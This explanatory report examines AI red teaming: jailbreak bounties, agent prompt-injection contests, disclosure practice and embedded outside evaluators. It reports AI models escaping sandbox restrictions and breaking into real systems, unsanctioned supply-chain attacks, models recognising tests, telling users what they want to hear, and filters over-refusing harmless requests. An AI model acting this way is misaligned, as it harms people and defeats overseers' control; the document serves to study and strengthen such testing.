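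Repairs to a model also tend to have side effects. curl's limit on headers inconvenienced almost nobody, but a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which models would not explain how to buy a can of coke. Filters have the same problem. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some harmless hacking questions so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and gave them a wider safety margin than those on earlier models. Widening the margin may stop a reported jailbreak, but ordinary security workers lose help with legitimate work.

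Retesting takes longer for the same reason that triage does. To be 95% confident that an attack now works less than 1% of the time, a company must see it fail about 300 times in a row. That tests only one attack against one version of the model. Each new version may behave differently, so the company should keep the test and rerun it, as OpenAI does with prompts from its outside testers. Companies also cannot repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

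### Disclosure: one flaw, several developers

Researchers found a way to make a model reproduce parts of its training data and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same weakness, according to Sinha and colleagues, who think better coordination might have prevented that. This episode is the clearest case for applying security practice to AI, because software companies have handled shared flaws for decades. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy, called universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs" in a discussion of Britain's tests of a frontier model.

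The CVE catalogue already works for the software around a model. The security firm Expel lists several CVE entries for ordinary software flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, along with the numbered update that fixes each one. An article from the trade association techUK (2025) argues that the CVE process will not work for threats to AI itself, because it was made for static code.

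Carnegie Mellon University says its coordination centre can review reports of AI flaws, assign CVE numbers and notify every affected company. Even without a fix, a number would let two developers confirm that they were discussing the same jailbreak. But an entry for a jailbreak would be much less useful to an administrator than the one for curl was, because it could not name a version that was certain to be safe and its list of affected models might be wrong within weeks. Giving every new wording of a jailbreak its own number would also add work. The CVE Program (2026) heard at a July forum that AI-assisted discovery was already increasing the workload at every stage, from triage to assigning numbers.

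Disclosure deadlines also need more thought. Ninety days gives a company time to finish a repair, but a deadline of any length is too short for a flaw that has no repair. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer periods and wider consultation for such flaws. But while a flaw is secret, users don't know to protect themselves, for example by removing an AI agent's access to their email. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general weakness and precautions against it early, and keep the working attack private for longer.

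### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues asked in early 2024 whether AI red teaming was doing much good. They examined six exercises: one each at Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, two at Anthropic, and the 2023 event at DEF CON. All six were called red teaming, but they had little else in common. Some companies ran a single round and others ran several. One exercise looked for threats to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Only three of the six led to published examples of what the testers had found, and none led to a full account of the cost.

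Feffer and colleagues found that all six exercises had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led a company to withhold its model. They concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verged on "security theater", a display that reassures regulators without making anyone safer. Since the exercises did find problems, the researchers' complaint was mainly about what companies and governments claimed for red teaming. Their evidence came from public documents, and they accepted that companies might be doing better work in private. They proposed questions for organisers, such as which version they would test, how much risk was acceptable, and who would fix the problems. A security team would settle most of these in its rules of engagement.

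Practice has become somewhat more consistent since then, but mostly within individual companies. OpenAI has published its procedure for campaigns, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now judge some jailbreaks against fixed lists of questions. There has been less progress between companies. Participants in a December 2024 workshop at CSET agreed that there were still no best practices, and the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed in 2026 still used different definitions and categories. The jailbreak severity scale is the most promising sign of agreement, but it is a draft and covers only one subject.

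The Fable 5 suspension complicates the finding that red teaming never stops a release. The government took a major model off the market, at least briefly, because of a reported jailbreak. But it did so after the launch and without an agreed way to measure how bad the jailbreak was.

### Whose values and whose work

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that better procedures would leave the most important questions unanswered, including who decides what counts as harm, who does the testing and how the work affects the testers. All four writers are Microsoft researchers, though they say their essay uses no inside information.

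They compare red teaming with content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. Social media companies first relied on their own employees, who judged posts largely by instinct and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. AI companies have also written their own lists of harms, mostly in private. A security method can make testing against such a list more thorough, but it can't show that the list is right. Kennedy and colleagues add that popular lists are too general for many places because norms differ. They have helped organise a test of cultural bias across nine Asia-Pacific countries.

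Working conditions also affect what testers find. In an early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its model behave badly. They made 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic published. But Feffer and colleagues found that people with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Experts with months to work explored different risks in more depth. These findings are better evidence for Gillespie and colleagues' argument than their own essay is, because they connect working conditions to results.

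Employees have more time and security than crowdworkers, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about it. Companies have also begun hiring contractors, often overseas, and Gillespie and colleagues fear those workers will have few protections. Volunteers can refuse, but they are usually unpaid and depend on the company to act on what they report.

The work can be distressing, as OpenAI concedes. A tester may have to imagine being a sex trafficker or a racist, plan what that person would ask, and read the answers. Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from reading and watching such material. Red teamers have to ask for it as well as look at it, so they may also suffer "moral injury", which is distress at having acted against their own moral code. Warnings, breaks, the right to choose subjects and talking to other testers can help, but non-disclosure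 agreements can make it hard to speak about the work. Therapists on call are not enough, because a person may need help and not ask for it. The organisers of the DEF CON event nevertheless took it as a good sign that nobody had used theirs.

There is little research on red teamers, so the size of this problem is unknown. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red have probably reduced the number of disturbing prompts that people have to write. They may not reduce the reading as much, because people still have to judge the worst or most doubtful answers. A company that believes it has automated the work may also spend less on looking after the people who remain.

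Supporters of the security approach accept much of this. Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists when a test involves social harm. They also recommend limiting testers' exposure to harmful content and offering them recovery services. The two sides still disagree about priorities, since CSET wants more attention to security flaws, while Gillespie and colleagues want more attention to the people who set the tests and carry them out. A company can do both, but it needs different specialists for each.

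### What carries over

The parts of security practice that govern people transfer best to AI. Rules of engagement, private reporting, credit for the finder and warnings to other affected companies work the same way whether the flaw is in a program or a model. So does planning tests around a realistic attacker. For the software around a model, the whole security process applies unchanged, including the use of CVE numbers.

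Triage, severity ratings and retesting need to become statistical. Staff should expect a report to give a success rate, run each test enough times to detect that rate, and retest whenever the model changes. Severity scores need dates and published rules. These changes mostly take money and staff time, and automated testing has made repeated tests much cheaper than they were in 2024.

Computer security's assumption that a repair ends the matter fails for AI. Users of curl could remove its header flaw by installing version 8.3.0. No one can yet offer an update that does the same for prompt injection, so owners have to keep limiting what their AI systems can reach. Security methods also can't settle what a model ought to say about a contested subject. A company needs people who know the subject and people affected by it to help decide that, and many of them will never have worked in security.

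## Do outside testers find what in-house teams miss?

Outside testers have repeatedly found serious flaws that a developer's own staff had missed, and in the best-documented cases the developer changed its product as a result. The main studies don't show whether outsiders are better than insiders at finding flaws, because none of them had both groups test the same system for the same time with the same access.

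### Government tests

The clearest cases come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two "novel" vulnerabilities CAISI found. A sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

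CAISI at first thought that the product's other defences made these flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it built a complete attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the agent before release but red-teamed the released product, so OpenAI's checks before launch had presumably missed both flaws.

The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain its filters. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

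OpenAI gave the institute access that an ordinary hacker would not have. It provided versions of the models with some guardrails removed, let the institute read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and switched off account bans. Without this access, some of these flaws would have been much harder to find. But OpenAI's staff presumably had at least as much access and still missed them.

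The same two government bodies tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists flaws they found before and after release. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. The company had shown the testers its records of known vulnerabilities, so they were less likely to report flaws it already knew about.

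NIST confirms that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security problems, but the details come from the companies, which had reason to present the work as a success. The UK AI Security Institute has published its own results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025 and records universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards the institute had tested.

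### What happened in Anthropic's jailbreak challenges

One team found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, which drew over 300,000 interactions and 3,700 hours of work. HackerOne advertises the same figures on its website but wrongly says that nobody found one. Anthropic has tested its classifiers with outsiders several times, and the results have varied.

The first test was a two-month bounty program run through HackerOne. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively took part. The program offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none got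 answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which gave it an unfair advantage, because a filter that blocks so much will stop many attacks by accident. No company could sell such a product. The partial successes were also less impressive than they looked, since the best-scoring reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading.

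One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that it had misconfigured the system, so users could see a short stretch of text after the filter had flagged an answer as harmful. The tester had exposed a mistake that Anthropic's staff had missed, but hadn't beaten the filter.

The second test, open to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and HackerOne both report 339 participants, more than 300,000 interactions and about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic decided that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

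HackerOne's claim probably comes from an interim announcement. On February 9, Jan Leike of Anthropic posted that someone had passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours, but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found", according to The Decoder. Another page on HackerOne's site, *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, correctly credits one team with a universal jailbreak.

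Success in the open contest depended on very few people. If Anthropic had picked 100 of the 339 participants at random, it would have left out the winning team about 70% of the time. The contest's success is hard to compare with the invited group's failure, because the questions were different and participants in the public test got immediate feedback from an automatic grader.

Anthropic then ran further bounty rounds against newer filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count an attack as "high-risk" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

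| Filter | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Checks each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also monitors activity inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

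The rounds did not all use the same questions and rewards, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the rows suggest that outsiders' findings helped. Anthropic designed the newer filters around weaknesses that further testing had exposed in the earlier version, and testers then found fewer flaws per attempt.

### What it means when nobody succeeds

A zero in such a table can mean that no universal jailbreak exists or that testers failed to find one. Statistics can help distinguish the two only under an assumption that rarely holds for attackers.

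If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% success rate the chance of 300 straight failures is only about 5% (0.99^300). In general, if n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, so 569,000 failures would put it at roughly 1 in 190,000.

The formula treats each try as a random draw from the same pool of attacks. It would suit a company measuring how often its filter fails on a random sample of known jailbreaks. A skilled attacker instead studies each reply, works out what the filter missed and changes the next attempt accordingly. They also need to succeed only once, because they can reuse a universal jailbreak on other questions or share it.

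The third filter in the table is an example of this problem. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic could have learned almost nothing about those experts' chances from an upper bound of 1 in 190,000 on the bounty hunters' success rate.

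Even without skilled attackers, finding no universal jailbreaks can be weak evidence when successes are rare. Testers found four in 695,000 attempts on the earliest filter, or about one per 174,000. If the production version were no better, there would still be about a 32% chance of finding none in its 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues have other evidence that it is better, including tests on a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, but the absence of a universal jailbreak adds little to that evidence.

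A test in which nobody succeeds is more useful as evidence of how much effort an attack takes. The four universal jailbreaks found on the earliest filter took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates. The only one found on the next filter took 100 hours. Nobody succeeded against the production version in 1,736 hours, so other people with similar skills, tools and rewards will probably struggle too. A government or criminal group with a larger budget might not. Sharma and colleagues concede that their testers might have found stronger attacks if they had been paid more.

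FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tries to measure in dollars how much effort it takes to jailbreak a model. It ran the same automated attacks on four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Developing one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject tested would cost an estimated $58. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro would also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

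FAR.AI warns that its result is "not a certificate of safety", since it tested only some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The result also doesn't conflict with the government's suspension of Fable 5 a month earlier, reportedly over a narrow jailbreak, because a model can resist every universal jailbreak that a tester tries and still give one dangerous answer.

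### The contest on AI agents

Gray Swan's contest on AI agents had the opposite problem, with so many successful attacks that the results were hard to interpret. In March and April 2025, the company and the British institute invited the public to attack agents in 44 simulated settings. For example, an agent might have access to medical files, and a participant would win by getting it to reveal another patient's records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and the prizes totaled $171,800.

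*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that the user typed directly.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly all the settings within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on others. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, so developers can't count on better models to solve the problem.

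However, the 62,000 successes do not represent 62,000 separate flaws. Some of the prizes rewarded the number of successes, so anyone with an attack that worked had good reason to reuse it. The organisers found groups of nearly identical prompts that succeeded in at least five settings. AI judges made the initial decisions, with human experts available for appeals. The agents used simulated tools, so nobody lost any money or data.

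The sponsors already knew that agents were vulnerable to hidden instructions. They learned from the contest how easily people could exploit this weakness and how many models shared it. Since no in-house team attacked the same 44 settings, we can't tell how much of this the developers would have found themselves.

Such contests have become regular. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of a Gray Swan contest on hidden instructions between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a new three-week public bounty that Reflection is co-sponsoring with other leading developers. Repeating the contests should make the results more useful, because organisers can check whether old attacks still work on new models.

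### What the public events found

The 2023 event at DEF CON was large, but it is poor evidence of what the developers had missed. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 examples of models misbehaving, and the judges accepted 2,702 (42%, although the slides list the rate as 45.39%). Each participant had only 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, so the event mainly tested what people could find quickly.

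According to the summary of the organisers' final report reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. The organisers also did not label the models' answers by company. A high success rate may therefore reflect unfinished models rather than poor in-house testing.

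The event's most interesting finding was that users who mention their preferences or personal details in ordinary conversation can unintentionally lead a model to tell them what they want to hear instead of the truth. A team that thinks only about attackers could easily overlook this, and a large, varied group is well suited to noticing it. The organisers do not say whether the developers already knew about this.

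The US government's pilot of autumn 2024, which included the film guide that was not supposed to reveal spoilers, enrolled 457 people. Kennedy and colleagues report that the organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference held that October. Four companies submitted office software or AI models for them to attack. The testers also had to judge whether a NIST list of AI risks was useful as a guide for red teaming.

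About 40 researchers found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards in a two-day exercise, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The report on the exercise never came out, so no one can check a result that would otherwise be some of the best evidence for public red teaming. A participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report was not released, and hints at a political reason by noting that it was January 2025, when the US administration changed.

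Kennedy and colleagues call the results of the exercise "scientifically significant" but do not say how many flaws it found. Without the report, outsiders can't tell whether the 139 were new to the companies or only to the testers, or how many were variations on the same flaw. The organisers claim more modestly that their exercise in Singapore produced useful data for building new tests. A developer can benefit from such data even if it already knew its model was biased.

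These events can also serve purposes other than finding unknown flaws. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation at three events, asks whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". An event can give people a say in what counts as harm even if it finds no jailbreaks new to the developer. Organisers should judge such an event by whether the developer listened, which the number of accepted submissions doesn't show.

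### Telling new findings from repeats

Most published totals include problems the developer already knew about. *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, by Rice, Sherrets and Prins, reports that 18 testers produced 26 valid findings in one day and over 100 in two weeks. But a finding can be valid without being new, and HackerOne doesn't say how many of these were new to its client.

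The British institute's tests give a rare example of the difference between discovering a new flaw and finding a known one that the developer had failed to fix. The institute tested safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak in each. The first took an expert 10 minutes using a publicly known flaw, while the second took over 7 hours because the expert had to develop a new attack.

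A known flaw can be as dangerous as a new one, but it calls for a different remedy. Testers with other skills may help a developer find flaws it has overlooked, but if it has left a known flaw open, more testers will only report it again. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its July tests belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. This suggests that the developers of the weaker models mostly needed to use what others had learned.

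Developers also choose which subjects to defend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. An outsider who quickly gets a toxic answer from a new model has probably found a subject the company considered a low priority.

Outsiders can't always tell what a company already knew. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with something they rely on, such as software from a supplier. The result is important, and the testers didn't need a jailbreak to produce it. But unless OpenAI says what its own tests had found, outsiders can't know whether the result surprised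 the company.

Discoveries are even harder to count across the industry. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that organisations rarely share the reports they receive, so a jailbreak that is new to one developer may have been reported to another a year earlier.

### Why nobody can yet say who is better

None of these studies gave insiders and outsiders equal time and access. Government testers had months and special privileges, while visitors to DEF CON had 50 minutes. Participants in Anthropic's challenges got feedback that an ordinary attacker would not get. Employees can test a system throughout its development, but companies, including Microsoft, seldom publish how long their employees spent testing or how many flaws they found.

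Even different groups of outsiders are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 submissions before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, and 16 of those submissions exceeded the company's risk thresholds. The British institute tested the same product with access to the reasoning of the product's monitors. Any difference in their results could come from skill, access or time. OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red don't help either, because they compare a machine with people.

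A developer could fairly test whether outsiders find flaws that its own staff miss by giving both groups the same version of a model, the same tools and the same number of hours. Before testing began, it would give a neutral judge a sealed list of the flaws it already knew about. Afterward, the judge would remove duplicates and compare the two groups' findings.

The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both groups had missed. Suppose that staff find 30 flaws, outsiders find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The outsiders have then found a third of the flaws that staff found. If they were equally likely to find any flaw, they have also found about a third of all the flaws, so the total is about 60. The two groups have found 40 between them, so both have missed about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate would probably be too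 low for AI, because both groups would tend to find the easy flaws first.

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence shows only that outsiders can find serious flaws in systems released by developers who had skilled staff and the best access. A company that relies only on its own team is therefore taking an avoidable risk. The evidence does not show that outsiders find more flaws per hour or per dollar, or that a large crowd is better than a few experts. Anthropic regards crowds and experts as complementary, with public bounties supplying many varied reports and specialist teams finding subtler flaws. That is plausible, but the discoveries that developers have most clearly confirmed came mainly from small expert teams that had been given unusually deep access.

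## How much access do outside testers need?

The outside teams with the best-confirmed discoveries had more access than ordinary users, but how much a tester needs depends on the claim they want to check. Any customer can show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but testing whether the developer's staff would notice if the model began tampering with the company's own computers requires access that customers don't have.

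### Five levels of access

| Access | What a tester can check | What a tester can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether a user can get a harmful answer or hijack an agent | Whether the model or a separate filter refused a request |
| The programming interface (API) | How often an attack works over thousands of tries | What the model would do without its safeguards |
| The model without its filters | What someone who got past the safeguards could do | How hard the safeguards are to get past |
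| The model's internals | Whether the model has abilities that it doesn't show in its answers | How staff use the model and respond to warnings |
| The company's documents and staff | Whether the company does what it says it does | Anything missing from the records that staff don't mention |

These levels don't always come together. Someone may read a company's confidential documents without being able to run the model, for example.

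The public product is the best place to test how all the defences work together, because a criminal would face the same defences. Testers can measure success rates through an API, but they may not know exactly what they are measuring. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic planned to weaken Claude Fable 5 for people using it to develop the most advanced AI models, in ways they couldn't see, but then changed the plan. Under the original plan, an outsider measuring how well Fable 5 did AI research might have recorded too low a score without knowing it.

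Testing a model without its filters can reveal behaviour that the filters would hide. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the institute had also given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. The results do not show how often the model would affect real people and organisations with its safeguards on, but they do show that an unfiltered model can do damage even when well-meaning experts are testing it.

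### The limits of black-box testing

The first three levels are all "black-box" access, in which testers send requests and see only the replies. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the first full argument against relying on it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They want auditors to have "white-box" access to the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds. They also want "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

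White-box access allows stronger attacks. Suppose a tester wants to add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a forbidden request so that the model will comply, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Changing any one of the 20 gives about two million versions. A black-box tester has to send a version to the model to learn whether it works better. A tester with the weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates how each of the two million changes would affect the chance of a forbidden answer. This takes roughly as much computing as a few ordinary requests. The tester then tries only the most promising changes and repeats the process.

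Testers who have a model's weights can retrain it. If a little retraining makes the model explain how to build a weapon, its earlier refusals had hidden that knowledge without removing it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss. Testers can also study the patterns of activity inside a model, which may show that it has detected a test even when its answer gives no sign of it.

Black-box testers already do well at proving that a flaw exists, which takes only one working attack. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, and Microsoft found people trading jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access is much stronger when a company claims that a flaw does not exist, because black-box testers who get no dangerous answers may have missed the right words. White-box methods reduce that doubt but can't remove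 it, because researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a large model.

Developers worry that outside access could let someone steal a model's weights. Casper and colleagues say a company can keep the weights and let testers run white-box calculations through a restricted interface, or have them work on its premises under contract. They also want auditors to publish what access they had, since a report of no problems is much weaker evidence if the auditor saw only the model's replies.

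### Why testing the final model may come too late

In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

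Apollo Research gives three reasons tests just before release are not enough. A company may use a model internally long before the public can, so a harmful model could already have run copies of itself without permission or corrupted the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to warnings. Finally, models may recognise tests and behave differently in them.

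The first two reasons are convincing for models that act on their own inside a company. Testers can't find out whether anyone reads the company's alarms by sending prompts to a finished product. These reasons matter much less for harm that begins when customers use the product, such as biased medical advice. The third reason supports more access, since evaluators can then look at records of real work as well as staged tests. However, a model that recognises a test in public may also recognise one inside the company.

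*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who would generally work in the developer's offices and have access comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks. They could talk to staff, read internal records and examine the systems that monitor and restrict the company's AI agents. Governments already send inspectors into banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

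METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was much closer to a conventional security red team than to a jailbreak contest, because the target was the company's defences.

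In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant computer systems. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues treat both visits as evidence that embedding can work, but the OpenAI visit is better evidence that working on site is not enough by itself.

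Preparing for outsiders can also make a company check its own records more carefully. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and found three. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's own staff found it, but they might not have done so then without METR's involvement. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

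### What Anthropic gave METR

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. The company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish some safety-relevant information because doing so would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions.

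Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. These details come from a company post reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

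METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public about the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, but it may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

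Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues understand Amodei's commitment to METR's kind of access as ongoing. They want assessments to run continuously because a model, its uses and its safeguards can all change within weeks.

### What OpenAI agreed with four organisations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different task:

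| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine efforts to control them | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own researchers and software for analysing models' internals | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
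| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | Versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for high scores | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |

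Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developer wants. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. It has also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitoring, following an earlier exercise of the same kind.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for its team. Did training reward a model for subverting its developers' controls? Can testers provoke such behaviour? Has it happened in OpenAI's internal use? And would the model's reasoning reveal it? The team will get computing power and tools to run its own tests.

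Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence behind a finding, so readers may have to trust Apollo without seeing that evidence.

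Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is due to start in early December. It will see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, along with models' written reasoning, and can use some of its own tests. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment.

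The public version of Transluce's report cannot include results about models used only inside OpenAI. This is a serious gap, since those models are a main reason for embedding evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. A larger assessment should follow in early 2027.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI is running the programme voluntarily. But he argues that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman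 described.

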